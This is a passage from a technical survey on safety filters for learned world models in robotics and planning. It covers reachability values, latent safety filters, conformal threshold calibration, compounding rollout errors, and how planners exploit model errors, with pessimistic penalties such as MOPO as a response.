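A log can be particularly poor evidence about the backup policy. Careful drivers rarely brake at full force near an obstacle, so their logs may contain almost none of the state–action pairs that determine which states are recoverable. Bastani avoids this problem by assuming known dynamics and accurate perception. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics and estimates their uncertainty, but still assumes that engineers already have a suitable backup controller and an invariant set for it.

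The backup policy determines how far ahead the check must predict. If halting a software agent between two tool calls ends all its effects, every harmless state is recoverable, so correctly predicting the next state is enough. If a job the agent has already started can keep deleting files after the halt, the check must predict further ahead.

A filter of this kind can refuse safe actions. Suppose a car is following a bend with a wall straight ahead, and its backup policy is to brake in a straight line. The car would pass the wall safely if it kept turning, but it will soon be too close to stop by braking. Bastani's filter considers only a switch to the backup policy after the next step, so it stops the car before that point. The gatekeeper filter also considers later switches, such as finishing the bend and then braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves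 that gatekeeper leaves the planner's action unchanged in every state where Bastani's filter does, and possibly in more. But gatekeeper relies on longer predictions, which a learned model is more likely to get wrong.

### Reachability values

Each recoverable set belongs to one backup policy, and a car that can't brake in time may still be able to swerve. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, considers every available action. It assigns each state a value V that satisfies

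V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z,a)) }.

V(z) is the lowest safety margin the system will reach from z if it always acts to keep that margin as high as possible. If V(z) is negative, failure from z is unavoidable. The minimum accounts for the worst moment of the trajectory, and the maximum corresponds to the best action at each step.

Let the margin ℓ be the car's distance from the wall, negative if the car is past it. If braking is the best available action, the value is V = ℓ − v²/10, where v is the car's speed. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, ℓ is 8 but V is −2, so the car will hit the wall even if it brakes. A next-state classifier uses only ℓ, so it accepts an action that leads to this state.

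V appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method starts with V = ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After one round, V is also negative wherever every action leads to failure at the next step. After k rounds, it is negative wherever failure is unavoidable within k steps, so the unsafe region grows backwards from the failures until it stops changing.

A filter can then accept an action if V(f(z,a)) > 0. From any state with a positive value, some action leads to another state with a positive value, and the filter can take that action whenever it rejects a proposed one. If f and V are exact, the same induction applies as for the recoverable set.

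### Latent safety filters

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn V inside a world model, which makes it possible to guard against failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling a bag of sweets. They fit the model to a log and train ℓ on images labelled safe or unsafe. Calculating V exactly needs a grid over all states, which is infeasible for a latent of 544 numbers, so they approximate it by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the model generates. To keep the model close to its data, they start each trajectory from a logged observation and, in their simplest task, limit it to 25 steps.

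At run time, the filter predicts one step ahead and accepts the action if the value of the predicted latent is above a small positive threshold. If the model predicts several possible next latents, the rule uses their average value, so an action with a small chance of disaster can still pass. The paper mentions using the lowest value among several samples as a more cautious alternative.

The first test of the method used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The world model was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random steering. The learned value misclassified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a policy learned from the true state and dynamics.

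The researchers then removed all right turns from the log. The new filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The missing action made this filter too cautious, but missing actions can also have the opposite effect. The equation takes the maximum over actions, so if a model wrongly predicts that an unlogged manoeuvre would save the system, V becomes too high and the filter too permissive.

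In a second simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded accident, the failure classifier ℓ classified only the last image as a failure, at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. V became negative at step 14, as they began to tip. The filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

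On a physical robot, a policy deliberately trained with bad examples spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. The filter also worked for Skittles bags of unfamiliar colours. It failed for bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions of motion did not generalise to them. They say that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the model, the classifier and the learned value can all be wrong. They also note that the world model needs some unsafe data to predict unsafe outcomes.

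Guarding against a new kind of failure ordinarily requires relearning V. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter on many possible constraints, so a user can specify what to avoid by providing an image. This makes the filter more flexible, but it still depends on what the latent contains.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy show that a safety filter can fail if the latent lacks the relevant quantity. Their robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with only an ordinary camera, which shows temperature poorly. In a simulated version, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before overheating, and the camera showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. The camera-based filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where the damage stayed invisible.

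### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A learned score needs a threshold, and its numerical value may mean very little. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from recorded hazards, so that a new hazard passes with at most a chosen probability δ. It works for any score:

1. Fix the encoder and the score function, and set aside n hazards that played no part in training them.
2. Compute the n risk scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
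3. Let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down, and set τ to the k-th smallest score.
4. Accept a new action only if its score is below τ.

The guarantee assumes that the n calibration scores and the new hazard's score are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It falls below τ only if it is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

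Mootz and colleagues calibrated the maze filters with 598 hazards and δ = 0.02. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, they set τ to the 11th smallest score, and the probability of accepting a new hazard is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. They took only one hazard from each episode, because hazards from the same episode share a block position and are not independent.

The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards to meet a target of δ. A 2% target requires 49, and a target of one in 10,000 requires 9,999, which may be more than a log of competent operators will ever contain.

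The bound is an average over possible calibration sets and new hazards. If the 598 hazards are independent draws and no two scores are equal, about one calibration set in three produces a threshold whose true error rate is above 2%. An engineer who has calibrated once doesn't know whether theirs is one of these. The bound also doesn't apply to each situation separately, so a filter can accept every hazard of one rare kind and still meet the target if it refuses nearly all the others.

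Calibration also can't supply information that the latent lacks. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Before calibration, the camera-based model predicted a risk below 20% for more than half of the action runs that caused a spill. They then calibrated on 50 real spills, with a target of 12%. The resulting threshold for the camera-based filter was a predicted risk of 2%, compared with 24% for a filter that also had a touch sensor. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-based filter only 18%.

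### How the latent determines the number of refusals

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues measures this directly from logged transitions. Their label includes recoverability, since an action also counts as a hazard if the ball makes contact while braking. In 2,500 simulated checks, braking always brought the ball to rest without a later contact. Refusing an action from a recoverable state therefore leaves the ball in a recoverable state, and only an accepted hazard can take it out of the recoverable set. By the conformal bound, a filtered step leaves the set with probability at most δ, but this risk accumulates over many steps.

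The researchers divided the log into 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They compared three places to use the safety labels:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. A classifier trained on the labels takes this latent and the action as its input.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a world model that also learns to predict the labels.
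- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels, while the planner keeps its original model.

If an encoder gives two states the same latent, a filter must treat an action the same way in both, even if the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) measures how much true safety can vary among states that share a latent. That calculation requires the true states, which a log of images doesn't contain.

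Mootz and colleagues replace it with a quantity they can count. Continuous latents almost never coincide, so they sort the latents into 100 groups and the actions into 9, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. Suppose one cell holds 40 safe transitions and no hazards, another holds 50 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third holds 10 safe transitions and 9 hazards. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard.

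The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse while accepting no logged hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe transitions in it. Refusing only these cells achieves the minimum. In the example, the filter must refuse 50 safe transitions because the second cell contains a single hazard.

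The table gives results for thresholds set at 2%. The rows on goals and on runs with neither a goal nor a contact cover the 109 of 150 planner episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal. The last two rows cover all 150 episodes.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
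| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Neither goal nor contact within 60 actions | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, as the theorem predicts, but they differ greatly in how well they respond to the block's position. To find out whether each latent retained the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave both scenes the same decision every time, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter on the safety latent was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. The filter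 on the jointly trained latent was right about both in only 10%, even though the safety labels had been added to the world model's training. The block was visible in the images, but a world model can predict its own next latent accurately even if the latent omits the block.

The overlap ranks the safety latent first, but it poorly predicts how many actions a real filter will refuse. The planner latent's overlap is about 96%, but its filter refuses only 30% of safe actions because a trained classifier can separate transitions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. With 200 latent groups instead of 100, it falls to 84–86% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent. Better information doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. A classifier with access to the simulator's full state refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier on the safety latent, so the refusal rate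 also depends on how well the classifier learns.

In the planner test, the ball made fewer wall contacts with the filters on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent than with the filter on the safety latent, largely because those two filters often stopped it before it had moved far. The filters are not fully comparable, because the safety latent used a different classifier in this test, which rejected 19.4% of safe actions on the logged data. The test also covers only one environment and one world model.

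The test doesn't confirm the 2% bound for planned actions, because it counts contacts per episode rather than the share of hazardous proposals that passed. The calibration hazards came from random pushes, and the planner may produce a different mix. If all the planner's hazards involved the block, the filter on the planner latent would accept about 15% of them instead of 1.8%, with the same score and threshold. A planner may also favour actions that the score wrongly rates as safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy avoided this mismatch by calibrating on spills caused by the policy they meant to filter, which required letting the robot spill rice 50 times.

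## How errors grow over many steps

To check a plan of 50 actions, a world model has to make 50 predictions, but it receives the real state only at the start. After the first step, it predicts each state from its own previous prediction, producing a trajectory called a rollout. Each step adds a new error to the earlier ones, so the predicted state drifts away from the true one. The drift can also carry the rollout to states unlike any in the log, where each new error is larger. A filter that checks one action at a time can avoid long rollouts, but it has a small chance of accepting a hazard at every step, so the chance that it accepts at least one grows with the number of steps.

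### Drift of the predicted state

Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the fitted model, both without randomness for now. After h actions, the environment is in state s_h, the model predicts ŝ_h, and the distance between them is e_h. If both then receive the same action a, the new distance has at most two parts:

e_{h+1} ≤ |f̂(ŝ_h,a) − f̂(s_h,a)| + |f̂(s_h,a) − f(s_h,a)|.

The left-hand part comes from giving the model a wrong input, and the right-hand part is the error it would make with the correct one. Suppose that the error with a correct input is never more than ε, and that one step of the model never multiplies the distance between two states by more than L, its Lipschitz constant. Then

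e_{h+1} ≤ L e_h + ε.

The rollout starts from the real state, so e_0 = 0. Repeating the inequality gives ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or εH if L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is:

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

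A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl has L below 1, because nearby starting points end up closer together. A pole balanced upright has L above 1, because a small difference in angle grows as the pole falls. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound for latent world models with the same three cases. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) states that L is normally above 1 in chaotic systems and when robots handle objects.

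The three bounds differ little at ten steps, so a short test may not reveal which case applies. When L is 1.1, halving the one-step error ε allows only about seven more steps before the bound reaches the same value. If the distances are in metres, a check based on the L = 1.1 bound would have to keep the robot 11.6 metres from every obstacle at step 50, so it would reject nearly every plan inside a building.

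Errors in real rollouts are usually smaller than this, because they partly cancel and L describes the worst step anywhere. They also level off, because a prediction can't get much worse once it is nearly unrelated to the true state. One recursive model that Li and colleagues tested on a simulated humanoid had a squared error of 0.39 after one step, 28.5 after 16, 49.5 after 100 and 51.0 after 200.

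### Rollouts that leave the data

The bound uses the same ε at every step, but a model is usually less accurate far from its data. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that a one-step model can produce a "fake" input, a state that can't occur in the environment, and then has to predict what follows from it. For example, a rollout might contain a ball halfway inside a wall, and no log can show where such a ball goes next.

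A small change to the derivation includes this effect. Let L now describe the true dynamics, so that ε has to cover the model's error at the predicted state instead of the true one. Suppose that the true trajectory stays among logged states, and that the model's error grows by c for each unit of distance from them. The predicted state is at most e_h away from the true one, so

e_{h+1} ≤ (L + c)e_h + ε.

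With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the bound at 50 steps is 11.6 instead of 0.50. All of the amplification comes from the model becoming less accurate farther from its data, since the environment doesn't amplify errors in this example.

### From prediction errors to accident risk

When the model predicts probabilities, one can measure its error at a state–action pair by the total variation distance,

TV(s,a) = ½ Σ |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|,

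where the sum runs over all next states s'. This is the share of probability that the model places on the wrong next states. The bound on trajectory risk from the first section, which multiplies this error by the number of steps, follows from replacing the model with the real environment one step at a time.

Let R_k be the chance of reaching the unsafe set within H steps if the real environment produces the first k steps and the model produces the rest. Then R_0 is the predicted risk and R_H is the real risk. R_k and R_{k+1} differ only in whether the model or the environment produces step k + 1. Everything before that step is real, so the state and action at that point have the distribution d_k that the new policy really produces. Each possible next state carries some later chance of an accident, between 0 and 1, which is the same in both cases. Moving a share TV(s,a) of the probability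 from some next states to others can therefore change the total risk by at most TV(s,a). Adding up the H changes gives

real risk ≤ predicted risk + Σ E_{d_k}[TV(s,a)],

where the sum runs from k = 0 to H − 1 and E is the average over d_k.

If the average error is 1% per step, a 50-step plan with a predicted risk of zero could have a real risk of up to 50%. Guaranteeing a real risk of at most 1% would require an average error of 0.02% or less.

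Engineers can't replace d_k with the distribution of pairs in the log, because held-out error can be zero while in-use error is large. The proof also works in reverse, with the model producing the first steps and the environment the later ones. The error is then averaged over the model's own rollouts, and engineers can generate as many of those as they want. But measuring the error on these rollouts still requires the real outcomes of the actions in them.

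Errors in predicted return, meaning total reward, grow faster than errors in risk. An accident counts once, but a wrong transition at step h can change the reward at all H − h later steps. If the reward per step is between 0 and R and the average error is ε, the return can be wrong by up to

Rε[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = RεH(H − 1)/2.

Asadi and colleagues prove a bound with the same weights for errors measured as distances between states. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the error is at most 12.25, and the largest possible return is 50. The bound grows with H², but the largest possible return grows with H, so the bound as a share of that return grows only in proportion to H.

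*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) uses a related bound to decide how far ahead to plan from each state. The method treats the model's one-step error like a reward, learns how much of it will accumulate over the next h steps, and gives less weight to rollouts that would accumulate a large error. In a maze where the model was perfect in three rooms and wrong in the fourth, this method learned successfully, while one with a fixed planning horizon diverged. But the bound contains an unknown constant, so engineers can't use it to calculate the step at which a rollout becomes unsafe to use.

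### Accumulated acceptance risk

Suppose that a filter accepts 2% of hazards, the level at which Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters, and that an episode has 60 actions. If every proposed action is a hazard and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%.

If only 16.8% of proposals are hazards, as in the maze log, the filter accepts a hazard on 0.336% of steps. The chance of accepting at least one is then about 18% per episode, which is the first section's estimate of roughly one in six, and about 87% over 600 steps. The theorem behind the 2% covers a single step from a recoverable state, so none of these figures contradict it.

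The errors are probably not independent, because the block stays in the same place throughout an episode, and a filter that misses it once may well miss it again. Repeated mistakes concentrate the false acceptances in fewer episodes. If the 0.336% rate holds at every step, the chance of at least one false acceptance in an episode can't exceed 60 × 0.336%, or about 20%, even without independence.

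Lowering this limit to 1% per episode would require the filter to accept only about one hazard in 1,000. Conformal calibration at that level needs about 1,000 independent hazards, and Mootz and colleagues had 598. If every proposal might be a hazard, the filter could accept only one hazard in 6,000, and calibration would need 5,999 hazards. The filter would also stop the robot more often, as the maze filters did with a stricter threshold.

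In the planner test from the previous section, only 7% of episodes ended in a contact with the filter on the safety latent and 4% with the filter on the planner latent, so 18% would have been a poor forecast. Episodes ended as soon as the ball reached the goal or touched something, often before 60 actions. In episodes where the goal was reachable, the filter on the safety latent also braked at least once 57% of the time and the filter on the planner latent 79%, and a stopped ball is unlikely to hit anything. Even when the filter had the simulator's exact state, 3% of episodes ended at a wall.

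*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) measures false acceptances among the actions that a trained policy executed. It labels an action unsafe if the rest of the episode contained a violation. The learned hazard critic classified a "non-negligible fraction" of the unsafe actions as safe. Some of these classifications may have been reasonable at the time, because the label also depends on what the policy did later.

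### What observing the real state corrects

A deployed filter observes the environment before every action, which largely prevents drift from accumulating. Each observation resets e_h to zero, or to the error of the sensors, and the next prediction is then wrong by at most ε. But observations don't reduce the accumulated acceptance risk, because a filter that makes 60 accurate observations still makes 60 decisions, each of which can be wrong.

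Observing the state also can't repair a safety value that engineers learned from imagined rollouts. The reachability value V from the previous section starts as the safety margin ℓ, and each round of calculation extends it one step further into the future. If the calculation uses a fitted model, each round evaluates V at a predicted state up to ε away from the true one. Suppose that ℓ changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and that the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L of at least 1. After k rounds, V can then change by up to L^k per unit of distance. Adding the errors from all rounds gives

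error in V after k rounds ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}),

which is the same sum as for a rollout. The robot may know exactly where it is and still use a value for that place that was wrong before anyone switched it on.

Some mistakes also can't be corrected by the time they are noticed. Even if the car on the wet road in the previous section measures its distance from the wall perfectly, it detects that it is slowing less than predicted only after it brakes, when it is too late to stop before the wall. A software agent can make an irreversible mistake in a single step by deleting the only copy of a file.

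*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses new observations to estimate the model's recent prediction errors and adapts the safety filter to them while the robot is running. The method improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but according to the paper, it is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The paper's theorem assumes that deployment trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. That assumption can fail once the filter starts taking recovery actions that the calibration set doesn't contain.

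Better prediction also has limits. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a safety filter for robot policies an exact simulator in place of a learned model. Safety rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third were still unsafe even though the filter's predictions contained no model error.

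### Training on longer rollouts

Engineers often train a model to predict one step ahead from a recorded state. They can instead train it on its own rollouts, so that its training inputs contain the kind of errors it will make in use.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared training on single steps with training on rollouts, using ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and holding out each recording once. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the model trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of the model trained on rollouts, and it was worse on every recording. In a closer look at two recordings, it also did worse than predicting the average state. At one step it was slightly more accurate than the model trained on rollouts, but not consistently across recordings. Someone choosing between the models by one-step error could therefore easily have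 picked the one that was much worse after seven seconds.

Long rollouts take a lot of computation, and early in training they consist mostly of errors. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stop training rollouts when the model becomes too uncertain. Five prediction heads on a shared network each predict the next state of an ANYmal robot. When their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops, and only the steps up to that point count. Rollouts get longer as the heads come to agree, up to a maximum of 32 steps. The log contained about 6 million transitions.

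The table gives average errors over three training runs, on a scale where always predicting the average state scores about 1.

| Length of training rollouts | Error, 32-step forecast | Error, 160-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Fixed at 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The 8-step model was the most accurate over 32 steps and the least accurate over 160. The adaptive method was as accurate over 32 steps as the model trained with fixed 32-step rollouts, and it used 72% fewer rollout steps in training.

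The researchers also drew the robot's predicted pose along one held-out rollout. Up to step 32, both the adaptive and the 8-step model predicted joint angles to within 0.03 radians (less than two degrees) of the truth. By step 96 the pose predicted by the 8-step model had collapsed, while the adaptive model was still only about 0.08 radians off at step 160. This is a single example, though, and on average the adaptive model's error at 160 steps was only 15% lower than the 8-step model's.

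The improvement also came from the schedule of rollout lengths, not from an ability to recognise bad predictions in use. When Zymla and colleagues replayed the same schedule without measuring disagreement, the model was just as accurate. They write that the threshold's purpose is "not to certify deployment-time rollouts", and they saw no clear difference between policies trained with the adaptive and fixed-length models. Training on rollouts also does not remove the need for relevant data. A published ANYmal model that its developers had trained on rollouts did no better on the researchers' log than always predicting the average state.

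Changes to the network can also limit the growth of errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, and proves that a rollout's distance from its starting point then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, H. This prevents extremely large predictions, but a prediction within that limit can still be on the wrong side of a wall.

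### Predicting many steps at once

A model can avoid feeding its errors back into itself by predicting several steps directly. In 2019, Asadi and colleagues proposed a model with a separate function for each horizon up to H. The function for horizon h takes the real starting state and the first h actions, and predicts the state after them. Their bound on the error in return no longer multiplies the model's errors by the weights H − h, so its main term grows with H − 1 instead of H(H − 1)/2. For H = 8, the longest horizon in their main experiments, this factor is 7 instead of 28. On three simple control tasks, agents that learned with the multi-step model did at least as well as those that used a one-step model.

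Their bound still contains a smaller term that grows with H², because it is harder to learn to predict the result of a longer action sequence. If a policy chooses each action from the predicted state, an error at one step can also change the later actions, even though the model never receives that predicted state as input.

Li and colleagues replace the separate functions with one network that compresses an action sequence of any length and predicts only the final state. On the simulated humanoid, its squared error after 100 steps was 5.8, compared with 49.5 for the recursive model trained on horizons of up to three steps. The recursive model also improved greatly when they retrained it to predict distant endpoints, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training objective. On a simulated cheetah taking random actions, however, direct prediction had a higher error at 200 steps than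 a recursive physics-based model. On a running task with a simulated walker, the direct model's error rose from 3.7 at 100 steps, the longest horizon in its training, to 18.9 at 200.

Li and colleagues say that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty of long horizons rather than removing it. With a fixed log, the difficulty becomes one of coverage. A one-step model could combine separate observations of the inspection robot's five settings, even though the log probably didn't contain the whole sequence. A model that takes the whole sequence as input has to learn from other sequences how the settings combine, and the log may contain nothing close to the sequence the planner proposes.

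A safety check also needs a prediction for every step before the endpoint, because a plan can pass through a wall at step 40 and end in an apparently safe place at step 100. These predictions are calculated separately, so they may not fit together into one possible trajectory.

Models that predict a whole segment also provide the intermediate states. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) trains a model that predicts all the following latents in one calculation from the current latent and a sequence of actions. Song, Wang and Li used it to train policies for 19 simulated humanoid tasks and to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs. The policies improved through new interaction with the environment, so the results don't show how well such a model would predict the results of unfamiliar actions if it were trained only on a fixed log. Diffusion models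 can also produce a whole segment, by starting from random noise and refining all its steps together. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton thesis, develops a diffusion world model for offline learning and compares it with one-step models. With either kind of model, a plan longer than one segment must join several segments, and errors can compound again from one segment to the next.

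### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

Even if a model can't avoid errors, it could estimate their likely size at each step. Singh tested this on a published ANYmal model that estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among its five prediction heads. The disagreement ranked predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error over 100 steps, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. At 100 steps, it did so only 4.6% of the time.

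Part of the problem was that the published code gave all five heads the same average prediction after every step, so their rollouts could not diverge. When each head continued from its own predictions, the range contained the true value 33% of the time.

Multiplying the disagreement by a constant can't fix this, because the necessary factor was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested the factors on the tenth. This brought the one-standard-deviation range close to its target at every horizon. But the two-standard-deviation range, which should contain the truth 95% of the time, contained it only 84% of the time at 100 steps, and a safety check depends on these rare, large errors. The published model may also have been trained on the same recordings. For Singh's own models, tested on recordings that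 weren't in their training data, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 cases.

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) estimates a "trust horizon", the number of steps for which a rollout remains accurate enough to use, and uses conformal calibration to make the estimate more cautious. If the model exactly respects a symmetry of the environment, such as rotation, a horizon calibrated for one direction also applies to the others. In a test with a sample of ten, the paper found no detectable relation between its certificates and the actual horizons, but a sample that small could easily have missed one.

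A confidence estimate that is accurate for the logged actions at every horizon can still be wrong for the actions a planner chooses. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that confidence has to depend on the action and the horizon, and that a system needs a defined response when confidence is low, such as a shorter rollout or a safe stop. It also recommends rechecking the estimates whenever the policy changes, because a controller goes to states that the model predicts will be useful, and this selection can invalidate ordinary calibration. With a fixed log, engineers can repeat that check only on the actions it contains.

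## How planning exploits model errors, and pessimistic models as a response

A planner usually compares many candidate plans and executes the one that looks best. If the model wrongly rates a few of them as safe or rewarding, those plans have an advantage in the comparison, so the selected plan is more likely than an average plan to be one the model rates wrongly. Researchers call this model exploitation. Since 2020 they have mostly responded with pessimism, which means assuming a bad outcome when the logged data leaves the outcome uncertain.

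### How selection multiplies errors

Suppose a planner generates 300 candidate plans, all of them truly unsafe, and the check passes each one by mistake with probability 1%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The check classifies about 99% of the plans correctly, but the planner executes only plans that pass, and in this case every plan that passes is unsafe.

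The problem remains when some candidates are safe. Suppose 10 of the 300 plans are safe and always pass. On average, about three of the 290 unsafe plans also pass, so a planner that picks at random among the passing plans chooses an unsafe one roughly one time in five. If the unsafe plans have higher predicted reward, perhaps because they cut a corner close to an obstacle, the planner chooses an unsafe plan whenever at least one passes, which happens about 95% of the time.

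The chance of a false acceptance depends on whether the model's mistakes are independent. If the 300 plans are small variations of a single plan, they may all pass or all fail together, and the chance stays near 1%. But many planners search in rounds and generate each round's candidates near the best ones from the round before, so the search moves towards any region where the model is too optimistic. Planners can also consider far more than 300 plans. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested planners that generated 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds before every action. If all of these were unsafe and the mistakes were independent, a false acceptance rate of one in a million would still let at least one through in about a third of searches.

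Predicted reward has the same problem. If 300 plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the model overestimates the plan with the highest predicted reward by about 2.9 standard deviations on average.

Calibrating the check before the search doesn't prevent this. Mootz and colleagues set their maze filter's threshold at the 11th lowest risk score among 598 hazards, so that one new hazard would pass with probability at most 1.8%. Suppose a planner proposes 300 new hazards whose scores are exchangeable with those 598. None of them passes only if the 11 lowest scores among all 898 hazards belong to the calibration set, so the chance that at least one passes is

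1 − (598/898) × (597/897) × … × (588/888) ≈ 99%.

The conformal theorem still holds, because it applies to a new hazard that nobody picked for its score. Suppose engineers want to keep the chance of any false acceptance among 300 candidates below 1%, without assuming independence. They would need a false-acceptance rate of one in 30,000 per candidate, and calibrating at that level requires 29,999 hazards. They could instead calibrate on the plans that the planner selects, but they would need the real outcomes of those plans, which a fixed log doesn't contain.

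### MOPO and the lower-bound proof

Offline reinforcement learning faced this problem early, because training a policy inside a model is also a search for actions that the model rates highly. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, cite an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that fitting a model to a log and then planning with it can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. The result in practice isn't always so bad. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, found that an ordinary model-based method with no protection against exploitation did much better on two offline tasks than a standard method without a model. They then added a penalty for model error:

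1. Fit a model, or an ensemble of several models, to the log.
2. Start from a logged state and let the current policy act in the model for a few steps.
3. Give each predicted transition the reward r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u estimates the model's error at that pair and λ sets the size of the penalty.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of predicted and logged transitions, then return to step 2.

If u is never smaller than the true model error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time, as in the earlier bound on accident risk. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let a reward k steps ahead be weighted by γ^k, with γ below 1. For a given policy, let V(s) be the expected return from state s in the real environment.

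Let J_k be the expected return if the model produces the first k transitions and the real environment produces the rest. Then J_0 is the real return, and J_k approaches the model's predicted return as k grows. J_k and J_{k+1} differ only in what produces transition k + 1, so

J_{k+1} − J_k = γ^{k+1} E[G(s_k,a_k)],

where G(s,a) is the average of V(s') when the model predicts s', minus the average when the environment produces it. The pair (s_k,a_k) comes from a rollout in the model. Adding up all the differences and rearranging gives

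real return = Σ γ^k E[r(s_k,a_k) − γG(s_k,a_k)].

V is always between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so G(s,a) is at most R/(1 − γ) times TV(s,a), the total variation distance from the previous section. Now set λ = γR/(1 − γ) and suppose that u(s,a) ≥ TV(s,a) for every pair. Then γG is at most λu, and

real return ≥ Σ γ^k E[r(s_k,a_k) − λu(s_k,a_k)].

The right-hand side is the penalised return, which engineers can estimate without interacting with the real environment. The inequality holds for every policy at once, so it holds for the one a search selects, however many policies the search compares.

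The guarantee fails if u is too small at pairs the policy uses. In the earlier example of two worlds with the same log, any model has an error of at least ½ at the untried action in one of the worlds, so u must be at least ½ at that pair to be valid in both. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 99 and the penalty for taking the action once is at least 49.5, about half of the largest possible return. A smaller penalty may be reasonable, but it assumes that the model generalises to the untried action.

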